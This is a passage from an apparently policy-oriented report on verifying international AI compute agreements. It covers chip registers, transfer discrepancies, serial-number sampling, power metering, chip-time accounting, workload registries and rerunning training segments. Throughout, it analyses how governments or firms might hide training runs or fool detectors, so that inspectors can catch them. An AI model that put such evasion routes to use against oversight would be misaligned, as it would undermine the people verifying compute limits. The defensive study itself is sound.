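Instead, the authorities could calculate the code with a secret key that the international body does not have. If every National Authority held the whole key, one careless or hostile member could expose every customer. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders, who must then work together to produce a code, which seems safer. But no code can hide a customer whose identity is already public, and the press would probably have named any customer that used 100,000 chips at a well-known site.

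Declaring ranges instead of exact figures works less well here than for Schedule 3 chemicals. Both of P's entries fall between 2.8 million and 7 million hours, so P's total could be anywhere from 5.6 million to 14 million, and the body cannot tell whether P passed the threshold. Narrower ranges would help, but they reveal almost as much as exact figures. Ranges are more suitable for data that other member states can see.

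If a customer worked for a defense ministry, the data center's declaration could list that customer's chips as a single block of government use, and the figures would still sum to the site's total. The CWC has a similarly brief form for national programs of protection against chemical weapons. It asks mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the armed forces have units for chemical defense. If a state files the form confidentially, the OPCW's database shows other members only that the state has filed and whether it has a program.

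A government could label a civilian project as defense work to exempt it. In a year, 6,000 H100s at 40% utilization can perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for seven training runs at the EU's threshold. The agreement could cap the number of exempt chips in each country, but military powers would resist a cap low enough to matter. If the agreement is meant to limit military AI, exempting defense work would defeat its purpose.

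**Encrypted computation.** The two authorities could use secure multi-party computation to find P's total without showing anyone their own figures. In units of 10,000 chip-hours, country A's figure is 432 and country B's is 360. Country A splits its figure into 815 and 617. These add up to 1,432, which stands for 432 because only the last three digits count. Country B splits its figure into 274 and 86.

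One server receives 815 and 274, adds them to get 1,089, and drops the thousands digit to leave 89. The other receives 617 and 86 and gets 703. The two results add up to 792, which represents 7.92 million chip-hours. Because each country picked its first number at random, neither server can work out a country's figure unless the two cooperate, so rival governments could run one each.

Publishing the total would still reveal too much in this case, because country A could subtract its own 4.32 million and learn country B's figure. The servers would have to calculate only whether the total was above 7 million, which takes a more complicated protocol. The technique has been practical for simple statistics for about a decade. Researchers at Boston University have used it to compare men's and women's pay across dozens of employers.

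Encryption does not ensure that the inputs are true. If country A entered 132 instead of 432, the servers would report that P was below the threshold, and no analyst would see the odd figure and question it. To discourage false entries, each authority could file a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry, combined with a random number, before the calculation. Inspectors could later pick some entries at random, request the originals and check them against the providers' bills.

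For a first agreement, the shared code with exact chip-hours looks best. It needs no new technology beyond the split key, and the body can still add up a group's use across borders. A National Authority should have to reveal the name behind a code if the total passes the threshold and no matching run declaration exists. In this example, both authorities would then name Company P, if each had traced its customer to the right parent.

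## Checking declared chips against sales, shipments and electricity use

The OPCW compares each country's declared exports of listed chemicals with its partners' declared imports and asks both governments to explain any large mismatch, called a transfer discrepancy. Chips seem well suited to the same check, since they are counted in whole units and most cross at least one border. But the chemical figures disagree more often than they match, mostly for mundane reasons, and many of those reasons would also apply to a chip register.

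*Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains when a difference between two states' declarations counts as a discrepancy. Either one state declares a transfer above the declaration threshold and the other declares none, or both declare it and their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for a Schedule 2B chemical is one tonne, so declarations of 3.0 and 2.2 tonnes would not be a discrepancy, but declarations of 3.0 and 1.8 tonnes would.

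For 2019, states declared 817 transfers above the thresholds, and 581 of them (71%) had discrepancies. For 2023, the OPCW counted 567 discrepancies among 807 such transfers (70%), involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives 75% for 2023 and between 66% and 74% for each of the six years before. Its online edition says the 2023 figure comes from a message the OPCW sent in January 2025, so the OPCW may have revised its count later. All these percentages are shares of the number of transfers, so they don't show how much of the trade by weight is in doubt.

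The OPCW's annual report gives no figure for how many discrepancies governments later resolved. Vestergaard and colleagues describe a slow process in which National Authorities file early in the year, the OPCW writes to them about mismatches in the summer, and an explanation takes from several months to more than a year. Some governments never answer, and an official dealing with an unfamiliar trading partner may struggle to find the right person to contact. If chip declarations followed that timetable, an explanation for chips that left a port in January 2027 might not arrive until late 2029.

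The OPCW can also close a case while some material remains unexplained. In an example from its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, country A reports exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and country B reports importing 20. Country A then finds that 20 of its tonnes were a different chemical. The gap falls from 35 tonnes to 15, below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW stops treating it as a discrepancy.

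### Why honest figures don't match

The table pairs each cause recorded in the chemical regime with a hypothetical equivalent for chips. The chemical examples come from the OPCW's guidance and from Vestergaard and colleagues.

| Cause | With chemicals | With chips |
|---|---|---|
| Different national limits | One state counts mixtures above 10% and declares 25.8 tonnes; the other counts those above 30% and declares 21 | One state counts every AI chip, the other only models under export control |
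| Unreported traders | A state applies the one-tonne limit to each trader and declares 1.2 tonnes; its partner declares 2.6 | Many small importers each bring in a few hundred chips |
| Timing | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | The same |
| Units | A company enters liters for kilograms, or one country reads "1,500" as one and a half | An importer counts eight-chip servers as single items |
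| Identity | A company overlooks a listed chemical in a flame retardant | An importer records AI servers as ordinary ones |
| Wrong country | A company names the buyer's country or a transit port | A Singapore firm buys chips that go straight to Malaysia |
| Customs gaps | Goods pass through a free port, or between members of a customs union | Chips move from the Netherlands to Germany without a customs declaration |

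The most common causes of the discrepancies for 2015 were differences in national rules and in how governments collected their data, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). Customs codes also contributed. Until 2017, phosgene shared an international code with several other chemicals, including thionyl chloride, so officials could not tell from a customs record alone which of them had crossed the border. The 33 most traded listed chemicals then got more specific codes. The share of transfers with discrepancies has not fallen since, which suggests that better codes help little while national rules still differ.

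Discrepancies on this scale are dangerous even if nearly all are innocent. Marshall, McAllister and Vestergaard (2023) warn in *MATCH* that someone could hide a diversion of chemicals in the "noise" of ordinary mistakes. An inspectorate with hundreds of open cases a year can't treat each one as a possible weapons program.

Declarations of Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. The sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW before any transfer, and for 2023 both sides declared 28 of the 29 transfers. The small number surely helps, but so does reporting each shipment separately, because officials can compare the two reports of a consignment while the records are recent. Yearly totals combine hundreds of sales before anyone compares them. Chip declarations should follow the Schedule 1 practice, at least for large consignments, with the seller and the buyer each filing the serial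 numbers.

Vestergaard and colleagues tested software that could do this kind of matching. The buyer and seller both enter a sale in a shared ledger, the program flags any difference, and either company can add a correction without erasing the original entry. The program then calculates the national totals. The trial covered 49 chemicals, but all the countries and trades in it were fictional. Its designers say that such a system would not remove every cause of discrepancies. It would also not reveal a sale that both companies kept out of the ledger. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group, suggests using AI to flag inconsistencies in declarations, with staff still making the judgments.

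### Three thousand missing chips

A National Authority can compare two countries' figures, or use the yearly balance described earlier to check whether a single country's or owner's figures add up.

Suppose a country that makes no chips has these figures for 2027. The import figure comes from the exporting countries' declarations, and the other figures come from the country's own declarations.

| Entry | H100s |
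|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 |
| Imported | 50,000 |
| Exported | 4,000 |
| Retired | 1,000 |
| Closing stock expected | 65,000 |
| Closing stock declared | 62,000 |
| Gap | 3,000 |

The gap alone does not establish guilt. Here are some explanations the National Authority would have to consider, with the evidence that would help confirm or rule out each.

| Explanation | Innocent or suspicious | Evidence |
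|---|---|---|
| The chips left the exporter in December and arrived in January | Innocent | Shipping papers, and the next stock count |
| A distributor still has them in a warehouse | Innocent | A visit |
| The manufacturer took back faulty chips and nobody recorded the export | Innocent | Warranty records |
| An owner forgot 375 servers with eight chips each | Probably innocent | Invoices and a recount |
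| Small firms bought them and did not know they had to report | Probably innocent | Distributors' customer lists |
| Someone sent them abroad without declaring it | Suspicious | The same serial numbers in another country |
| An owner installed them at an undeclared site | Suspicious | Electricity records, then an inspection |

The next quarter's count would settle many of these cases, because it would include late shipments but not smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, 3,000 H100s cost more than $90 million, so an honest buyer should be able to produce invoices, delivery notes and probably an insurance policy. If nobody can, the matter is serious, because that many chips at 40% utilization could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in just over three months.

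A chip agreement that copied the OPCW's rule literally would miss this gap. The rule uses the declaration threshold as its tolerance, and a sensible declaration threshold for chips is around 10,000. A country with five trading partners could then lose nearly 50,000 chips a year without exceeding the tolerance with any of them. Chemicals need some tolerance because companies have to estimate weights and concentrations. Chips can be counted, so a tolerance of perhaps 100 for each pair of countries would be enough to spare officials the trivial cases.

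The figures can balance even when an owner is hiding chips. The owner could falsely report the 3,000 chips as scrapped, or keep declaring them at one site after moving them elsewhere. Errors can also cancel out, as when 3,000 chips are smuggled in and another 3,000 are smuggled out. To catch these cases, inspectors need to know which chips an owner has, not just how many.

### Sales records, customs data and serial numbers

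Manufacturers' sales records are the best starting point, because few companies make AI chips and they know how many they shipped. Inspectors could also check the manufacturers' figures against the memory and packaging they bought. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. If a chipmaker declared five million chips but had bought enough memory for six million, it would have to explain the difference.

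Sales records name only the first buyer, which is often a company that builds or distributes servers. Nvidia's records can show what it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, but not whether anyone later shipped the hardware to China.

Customs records track shipments across borders and come from officials rather than from the seller. Some National Authorities can look up import and export records directly, and a few are themselves the customs service. Others told Vestergaard and colleagues that customs was a "black box" to them. A chip agreement should therefore give every National Authority a legal right to see these records. Even then, AI chips would be hard to pick out because they have no international customs code of their own, a problem that chemicals also had before 2017, and an AI server can share a code with ordinary servers. In the meantime, the declared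 value can help identify AI servers, since eight H100s alone cost about $250,000, far more than an ordinary server, although a smuggler would presumably lie about the value too.

Some governments base their chemical figures on export permits, so they count shipments that the seller canceled after getting the permit. Export licenses for chips have the same flaw because they show what a company was allowed to send. Officials should count deliveries instead.

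Serial numbers can show which chips are missing as well as how many. In the example, the manufacturers would supply 50,000 serial numbers for the year's imports. The National Authority would cross off each one that an owner had declared, exported or retired, and then ask the distributors to name the buyers of the remaining chips.

Serial numbers also make sampling possible. Suppose the owners claimed to have all 65,000 chips when 3,000 were missing. An inspector who picked 100 serial numbers at random from the national list and asked to see those chips would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The chips might be at a dozen sites, so this could take a dozen visits, and the owners must not have time to move hardware between sites. The inspector should read the serial number electronically from the chip where possible, since a label is easy to copy.

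### Why an electricity meter cannot count chips

Chip models differ in how much power they draw, but a meter could not give an exact count even if all of a site's AI chips were H100s. If a site draws 20 MW on average and its computing equipment uses 16 MW of that, the equipment could be 16,000 H100s at full power (roughly 1 kW each), about 26,700 averaging 60% of full power, or 12,000 at full power alongside 4 MW of ordinary servers. Chips in storage draw no power, so the reading would not include them.

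Small changes are even harder to detect from electricity use. Removing 3,000 chips from a site with 50,000 would cut its electricity consumption by about 6%. If warm weather raised the site's power usage effectiveness from 1.2 to 1.3, consumption would rise by about 8%, more than offsetting the drop.

Power readings can reveal large errors in a declaration. If a site declared 5,000 H100s but drew 20 MW day and night, the declared chips would leave about 11 MW unexplained. The owner might resolve the discrepancy by showing inspectors a hall of ordinary servers. Power readings are therefore good for deciding which sites to visit.

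### Finding a site that nobody declared

All the checks so far start from a filed entry, or at least a known sale. The best public evidence on how hard it is to find an undeclared site comes from Epoch AI's data, reported by Koopmanschap and Barten in July 2026.

Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. At least 12.6 million chips therefore had a known owner but no publicly identified location.

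A government with tax files, utility records and the power to demand answers should do far better than Epoch's 15%, because Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Most of the unlocated chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that their owners would declare if the law required it.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That seems too optimistic, because a company or government whose purchases are well known could still put some of its chips in a secret building, and those chips would still appear as traced in Epoch's ownership figures. The limit holds only if somebody has also checked where the traced chips are.

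Satellite images can help locate data centers, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters with a row of cooling towers outside. This is unusual for a building of that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100 kW site, with about 100 chips, fits into a 12-meter container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

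The evidence for a limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes largely from one image classifier, which recognized every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies probably have better methods. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The owner might put the chips inside a steelworks that already had a large power supply and plenty of cooling.

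Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but of the same roofs, and they need permission to fly over them. Utility records are more promising where the government cooperates. AI sites tend to use a lot of power at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads, so a search for 10 MW sites would give officials a list of candidates they could visit. A 100 kW site would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

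Permits can reveal a site before it opens. A large data center usually needs permission for the building, the grid connection and the backup generators, and Epoch used such documents to confirm details of the sites it found. But permits show planned power, not installed chips. A few hundred chips in an existing office may need no new permit, and a government running a secret site would be unlikely to publish one.

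| Source | Catching a wrong entry | Finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' sales records | Very useful for totals | Useful, because they name a buyer to question |
| Customs data | Useful if officials can identify the chips | Some use, because they name an importer |
| Serial numbers | Very useful with visits | Little use until a chip turns up |
| Power meters | Only for large errors | Useful above about 10 MW if the utility cooperates |
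| Permits | Some use for planned power | Useful for large new buildings |
| Satellite images | Little use | Useful above about 10 MW |

None of the sources in the last column works well for small sites or against a government that controls its own utilities and permits. In those cases inspectors would depend more on intelligence and insiders, though a small site employs few people who could talk. Tracking every new chip from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would make the search for hidden capacity less important. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then need to search only once, when the agreement began.

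### Resale, smuggling and chips sold before the agreement

Tracking chips from the factory gets harder once owners sell them used. A cloud provider that replaces 20,000 H100s may sell them in small lots to buyers below the declaration threshold, and someone could then assemble an undeclared cluster of 10,000 through 200 purchases of 50. A rule could keep each chip on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed its serial number. Sellers would then have a strong reason to deal with buyers who file, and the National Authority could see when one buyer was accumulating chips from many sources.

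Comparing exports with imports does not detect smuggling, because the smuggler declares no export, the buyer declares no import, and the two governments' figures agree. The stock balance in the country the chips left should show the loss, which is one reason to run both checks. But that check also fails if the owner reports the chips as scrapped, so retirement should require proof of destruction, such as the broken chips or a certificate from an approved recycler that inspectors can audit. Visits also help. In 2024, a US official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian data center, which confirmed that it was there that day. If inspectors record serial numbers on such visits, the next inspector can check whether the same equipment is still there.

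Countries outside the agreement would file no import figures. The chemical regime has this gap on a small scale. Seven member states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members for 2023, and there are no importers' declarations to compare with theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten's model would by default deny any transfer of chips outside the system. A more modest agreement could allow the sale if the buyer accepted regular checks of serial numbers, and the exporting state would keep those chips on its own list.

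That leaves the chips already sold, which include all of Epoch's 20.2 million. If owners failed to declare 5% of those, about a million chips would be missing from the declarations, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Old chips matter less each year as they fail and newer ones outperform them, but more efficient training methods counteract this by getting more out of the same hardware.

Manufacturers could submit the serial number and first buyer of every AI chip they had shipped since about 2022. National Authorities would cross off the declared chips and trace the rest from buyer to buyer, starting with the newest chips and the largest orders. Some trails would end at a bankrupt firm or a distributor with no records. Those chips should stay on a shared list of missing hardware, so that an inspector who found one in a data center years later would know it had never been declared.

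## Checking declared training runs against available computing time

A chip can do a limited amount of work in a day, so the work declared at a site should account for the time its chips had available. If much of that time is unaccounted for, the owner may have omitted a training run. This check can't detect runs on undeclared chips.

### Adding up the chip-time

The calculation resembles the yearly chip balance, but it counts chip-days (one chip for one day) instead of chips:

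Unexplained time = time available − time spent on declared work − idle time

Suppose a site had 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its owner declared the following work.

| Entry | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available | 9.00 |
| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | 2.93 |
| Smaller runs and experiments | 0.50 |
| Inference for customers | 4.20 |
| Chips idle or under repair | 0.47 |
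| Unexplained | 0.90 |

The unexplained 10% is 900,000 chip-days. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, that is enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. The owner might have forgotten to log a failed run, or might have trained a second model.

The next table shows the share of the same site's computing time that a single hidden run would need. A limit on unexplained time can rule out the run only if it is below that share.

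| Size of hidden run | 90 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit | 90 days, 50% utilization, 8-bit | One year, 50% utilization, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.32% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33% | 13% | 3.2% |

Inspectors should assume the more efficient case, because a developer that can hide only a little computing time has a strong reason to use it efficiently. They should also add up the unexplained time over a year, because an owner could otherwise hide a little each quarter. An owner with ten such sites could spread a run across all of them. To rule out a single run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain all but 0.03% of its computing time, and few companies are likely to keep records good enough to do that.

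Accounting alone therefore looks useful against hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP at individual sites, and against runs of 10^25 FLOP at sites with around 10,000 chips, where such a run would use 13% of a quarter's computing time. An allowance in chip-hours for each owner would work better than a percentage, which would let the largest owners hide the most computing. The limit of 2.8 million chip-hours a year suggested earlier for cloud customers would also work here.

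### Time that a run did not need

An owner could also make its declared work match the available computing time by exaggerating how long that work took. If the run of 10^26 FLOP achieved 40% utilization but the developer reported 30%, the declared total would be 3.90 million chip-days instead of 2.93 million. The difference would be enough for a hidden run of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilization is hard to check from outside. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the workload, although about 50% is common in training. The paper describes three ways to deal with this.

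Inspectors could credit each run only with the time an efficient developer would have needed. At an assumed 50% utilization, the 10^26 FLOP run would be credited with 2.34 million chip-days. An honest developer that achieved 40% would then have almost 600,000 chip-days it couldn't explain, enough for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper suggests helping such developers become more efficient, possibly with compensation, but rival governments may not want to improve each other's training.

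Another approach estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. This estimate can exceed the declared figure because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared run of 10^25. Inspectors would have to cap this repetition, or a developer could describe a second run as repeated work. The number of operations per unit of electricity also varies with temperature, number format and how often the chip reads its memory.

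The third approach compares power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, and accepts only the hours that match. Researchers tested a version of this in 2026.

Claims of idle time also need checking. If an owner claimed that 10,000 of its 100,000 chips were idle, a power meter for the whole site might not show whether this was true, because a change in the weather can alter the power needed for cooling by about as much as those chips would use. Meters on individual servers would be much more informative.

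### Comparing the provider's report with the developer's

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has separate records of the same work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American providers use cluster logs, bills and usage records to calculate each customer's total FLOP with the hardware formula. The providers would report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year.

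Chip-hours are better than FLOP for checking a declared training run. A provider that doesn't measure utilization might have to ask the customer for it to calculate FLOP, and the provider's total would then agree with the customer's without confirming it. The provider's bills are independent evidence of the chip-hours.

Suppose a provider reports that a developer rented 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The developer declares one run, which used the same chips for 50 days, or 60 million chip-hours. The undeclared 12 million chip-hours could supply about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The table gives possible explanations for this and other mismatches.

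| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The provider reports more hours | The developer paid for idle chips, ran tests or served customers | It trained a second model |
| The developer reports more hours | It also used its own chips or another provider's | The provider has undeclared chips, or the developer is covering for other work |
| The provider reports a large customer, but nobody declares a run | The customer only ran finished models | The customer hid a run |
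| A developer declares a run, but no provider reports it | The developer used its own chips, or someone entered the wrong company code | The run took place at an undeclared site |

Dates would help narrow these down. If the extra ten days came before the run, the developer was probably testing the cluster, and its logs should show short jobs that often failed. Ten days of steady work on all 50,000 chips after the run ended would be much harder to explain.

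A mismatch also gives some indication of who is responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a provider that reports a violation probably wasn't involved, while one that doesn't report a large violation on its own chips may have been. Matching reports prove little, however, if the same government directs both companies.

### Registries and power readings

Inspectors who wanted more than totals could ask for a workload registry, a log of what each group of chips did and when. A basic registry would list each job's chips, start and end times, and general type, such as training or inference. Inspectors could check that no chip was doing two jobs at once and that the jobs matched the bills and electricity readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that providers' data systems already cover the main indicators needed for this kind of monitoring.

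Scher and Thiergart estimate that registries would take less than a year to set up. The registry they propose would contain everything needed to repeat a training run, so they would let inspectors use it only in encrypted form or inside a secure data center.

The operator writes the registry and could mislabel training as inference. Both consist of the same basic arithmetic, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could make one resemble the other with a tolerable loss of speed. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to watch the operator run its normal, permitted work and record the chips' power use. The inspector would need to see the code again only if the readings later changed significantly.

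Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. A probe on the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of inference and idle time. During a day of monitoring, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

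These results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large hidden run should cause.

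The detector also depends on an honest initial recording. When the recording left out a permitted kind of work, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which would at least alert inspectors to the mistake. But if the operator managed to include some training in the recording, the detector could miss later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson didn't test an operator that adjusted its methods in response to the detector.

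Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites trained their detectors on examples of both training and inference and reached 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection stayed high against most attempts at disguise but fell sharply against some that the detectors had not seen before. This is progress, since in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise. That paper also points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

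Limiting the links between small groups of chips avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can exclude each group from their search for a large training run without knowing what it computed. Scher and Thiergart think operators could impose these limits within a year, though slow connections could also prevent permitted work with images or video.

### Records of saved training stages

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips record evidence of their own work. At random times, software built into the chip would save a copy of the part of a model's weights in its memory and store a cryptographic fingerprint of that copy where the chip's owner could not alter it. The developer would keep a full record of each run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the model from successive stages.

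Inspectors would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. For every fingerprint of model weights found on a chip, the developer would have to produce a record of the training that led to those weights. A developer that couldn't do so, or whose record described a forbidden run, would be in breach.

This method can find a run that uses a small share of an owner's chips. Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s continues a training run to twice a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Only copies saved after the run passes the limit are evidence of a violation. At full speed, the second half of the run would occupy about 3,900 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold one from that half. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.7% chance of containing evidence, and inspectors who check 62 chips a month (744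 a year) have a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit gives a similar figure, 771 chips a year, for a run of almost the same size.

The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips. For Epoch's 20.2 million chips, treated as H100s, the same method would take about 156,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would need roughly 160 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. To catch a run of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 13,300 of the owner's 100,000 chips every year.

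The main obstacle is the hardware, because existing chips may not be secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chips also do work other than AI training, and Shavit had no reliable method for distinguishing the two on the chip, so the plan would at first exempt some chips.

Developers could start without new chips by saving the stages and filing the fingerprints as they trained. This would make it harder to invent a run's history afterwards, but a developer could still hide a run by keeping no records of it.

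*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping the evidence outside the chips. The inspectorate would fingerprint and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. Storing the data itself would be impractical for inspectors. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recording all traffic at a single monitoring point could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

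### Rerunning a sample of declared work

Repeating part of a run is the most intrusive of these checks, because it requires the developer's data, code and weights. Shavit adapted it from a method that researchers had developed for proving who trained a model. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer files fingerprints of its training data, settings and saved stages.
2. Inspectors choose several pairs of neighboring stages at random.
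3. The developer loads the original files onto a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have checked and disconnected from outside networks.
4. The cluster repeats the training between each pair and compares its result with the later stage, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware.
5. Inspectors learn whether the results match but don't see the files.

If a training run of 10^26 FLOP were divided into 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them would take 10^24 FLOP, or about 29 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. If a tenth of the segments were false, a random sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one false segment, and a sample of 22 would have a 90% chance.

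Sampling is much less effective against a record that is false in only a few places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends adding tests that need little computation and that inspectors can apply to every segment. Researchers have defeated early versions of the method, and nobody has yet proved any version secure. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces much of its training data during the run. The developer can't file fingerprints of that data in advance, and inspectors can't require the developer to use the data in a random order, which is one of the better defenses against forged records.

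Even a perfect match shows only that the declared run took place. To rule out an undeclared run, inspectors also need the chip-time accounts. The rerun helps check those accounts because it confirms how many operations the declared work required. The accounts in turn limit how much spare computing a developer could use to forge a convincing record.

### What is feasible now

The main proposals broadly agree on which tools are missing but differ on how much governments could verify without them.

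| Proposal | Possible now or soon | Needs new hardware or more research |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Voluntary training records, practice inspections | Chips that log their work securely, reliable tests for forged records |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registries, limits on chip links and basic accounting, each within a year | Rerunning (1–5 years), secure monitoring devices for chips (2–5 years) |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblower programs, staff interviews, national intelligence | Secure chips, traffic monitors, power sensors, trusted clusters |
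| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources | Checks on what data centers compute, after about five years of serious effort |

Harack and colleagues would install purpose-built verification devices in data centers and create a separate data center, checked by all sides, where computers could examine sensitive records privately. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an agreement needed very soon, because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, an inspector who could read all the code at a site wouldn't need a sophisticated sensor. Both views could be right, since Harack and colleagues assume that governments will protect their secrets, while Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be frightened enough to give some up.

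The estimate that accounting could be ready in less than a year seems optimistic, because full accounting depends partly on rerunning, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take longer. A version ready within a year would leave much of the declared work unverified.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the whole system. Three are technical: features built into chips, monitors of the traffic between them, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. An inspector could privately show some of these employees the company's list of runs and ask whether any were missing. Such interviews require no new hardware. However, a government could restrict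 a secret run to a small, loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a run needs.

Confidential work is hard to check. Customers may refuse to let anyone copy their data to a trusted cluster, and a defense ministry may refuse even to say whether its chips are training a model. Inspectors would have to count those chips' time as unexplained, though limiting the speed of their outside connections could prevent them from joining a larger training run elsewhere.

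### Declarations without these checks

Even without the stronger checks, governments would learn from run declarations what honest developers were doing, and they could catch some false entries with simple arithmetic. For example, 10,000 H100s can't perform 10^26 operations in 30 days, because even at full speed with 8-bit numbers they would manage only about half that. Governments could also compare the provider's bills with the developer's declaration, which needs no new technology. To hide a large run on rented chips, a developer would then need either the provider's help or a false declaration carefully made to match the bills.

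Later evidence can also show that a written declaration was false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing some programs securely until better tests exist. If developers had to keep their training records for ten years, a developer that hid a run in 2027 would risk being caught by methods inspectors might have in 2037. That risk would probably deter a company more than a government that expected a decisive advantage within a year or two.

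## Late, incomplete and missing declarations

Inspectors cannot check a declaration until they receive it. Nearly a quarter of the states that declared chemical activities for 2024 missed the deadline, and almost half of the CWC's members sent nothing for that year.

Lateness is the easiest failure to measure but often the least serious. Suppose a country has 12 AI sites to declare by 31 March.

| Failure | What the country does | How others could find out |
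|---|---|---|
| Late | Sends all 12 entries on 20 April | From the date |
| Incomplete | Sends 11 entries on time and omits a site | By comparing the list with sales, power or satellite data |
| Wrong | Sends 12 entries on time, but one gives 12,000 chips instead of 20,000 | By checking sales records or visiting the site |
| Missing | Sends nothing | Only if they know that it had something to declare |

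The OPCW's punctuality figures cover only lateness. By the same measure, a country that hid a site or falsified its chip count would still be punctual if it filed by the deadline.

### How many states file on time

Forty-eight states were late in declaring their activities for 2003, the most for any year up to 2023. Eight were late for 2018 and 28 for 2019, whose deadline fell early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the OPCW, 20 of 88 states were late for 2023, so 77% were on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the same rate for 2024, with 69 states on time and 21 late. For 2025, 66 states met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

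These percentages somewhat overstate how punctual states are. If a state files one part of its declaration by the deadline, the OPCW counts the whole declaration as on time. In 2021, for example, Denmark sent most of its forms on the last permitted day and its Schedule 1 form six weeks later, and the OPCW did not count it as late. The rate also falls as late declarations arrive. The OPCW put the rate for 2023 at 82% at the end of May 2024, but by December it was 77%.

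The OPCW publishes the date of each declaration, which shows how late the 21 states were for 2024.

| Delay | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 6 | Belgium, Iraq and Latvia (1 day each) |
| 8 to 30 days | 4 | Denmark (16 days) |
| 31 to 90 days | 5 | Nigeria (35 days) |
| More than 90 days | 6 | Kuwait (364 days) |

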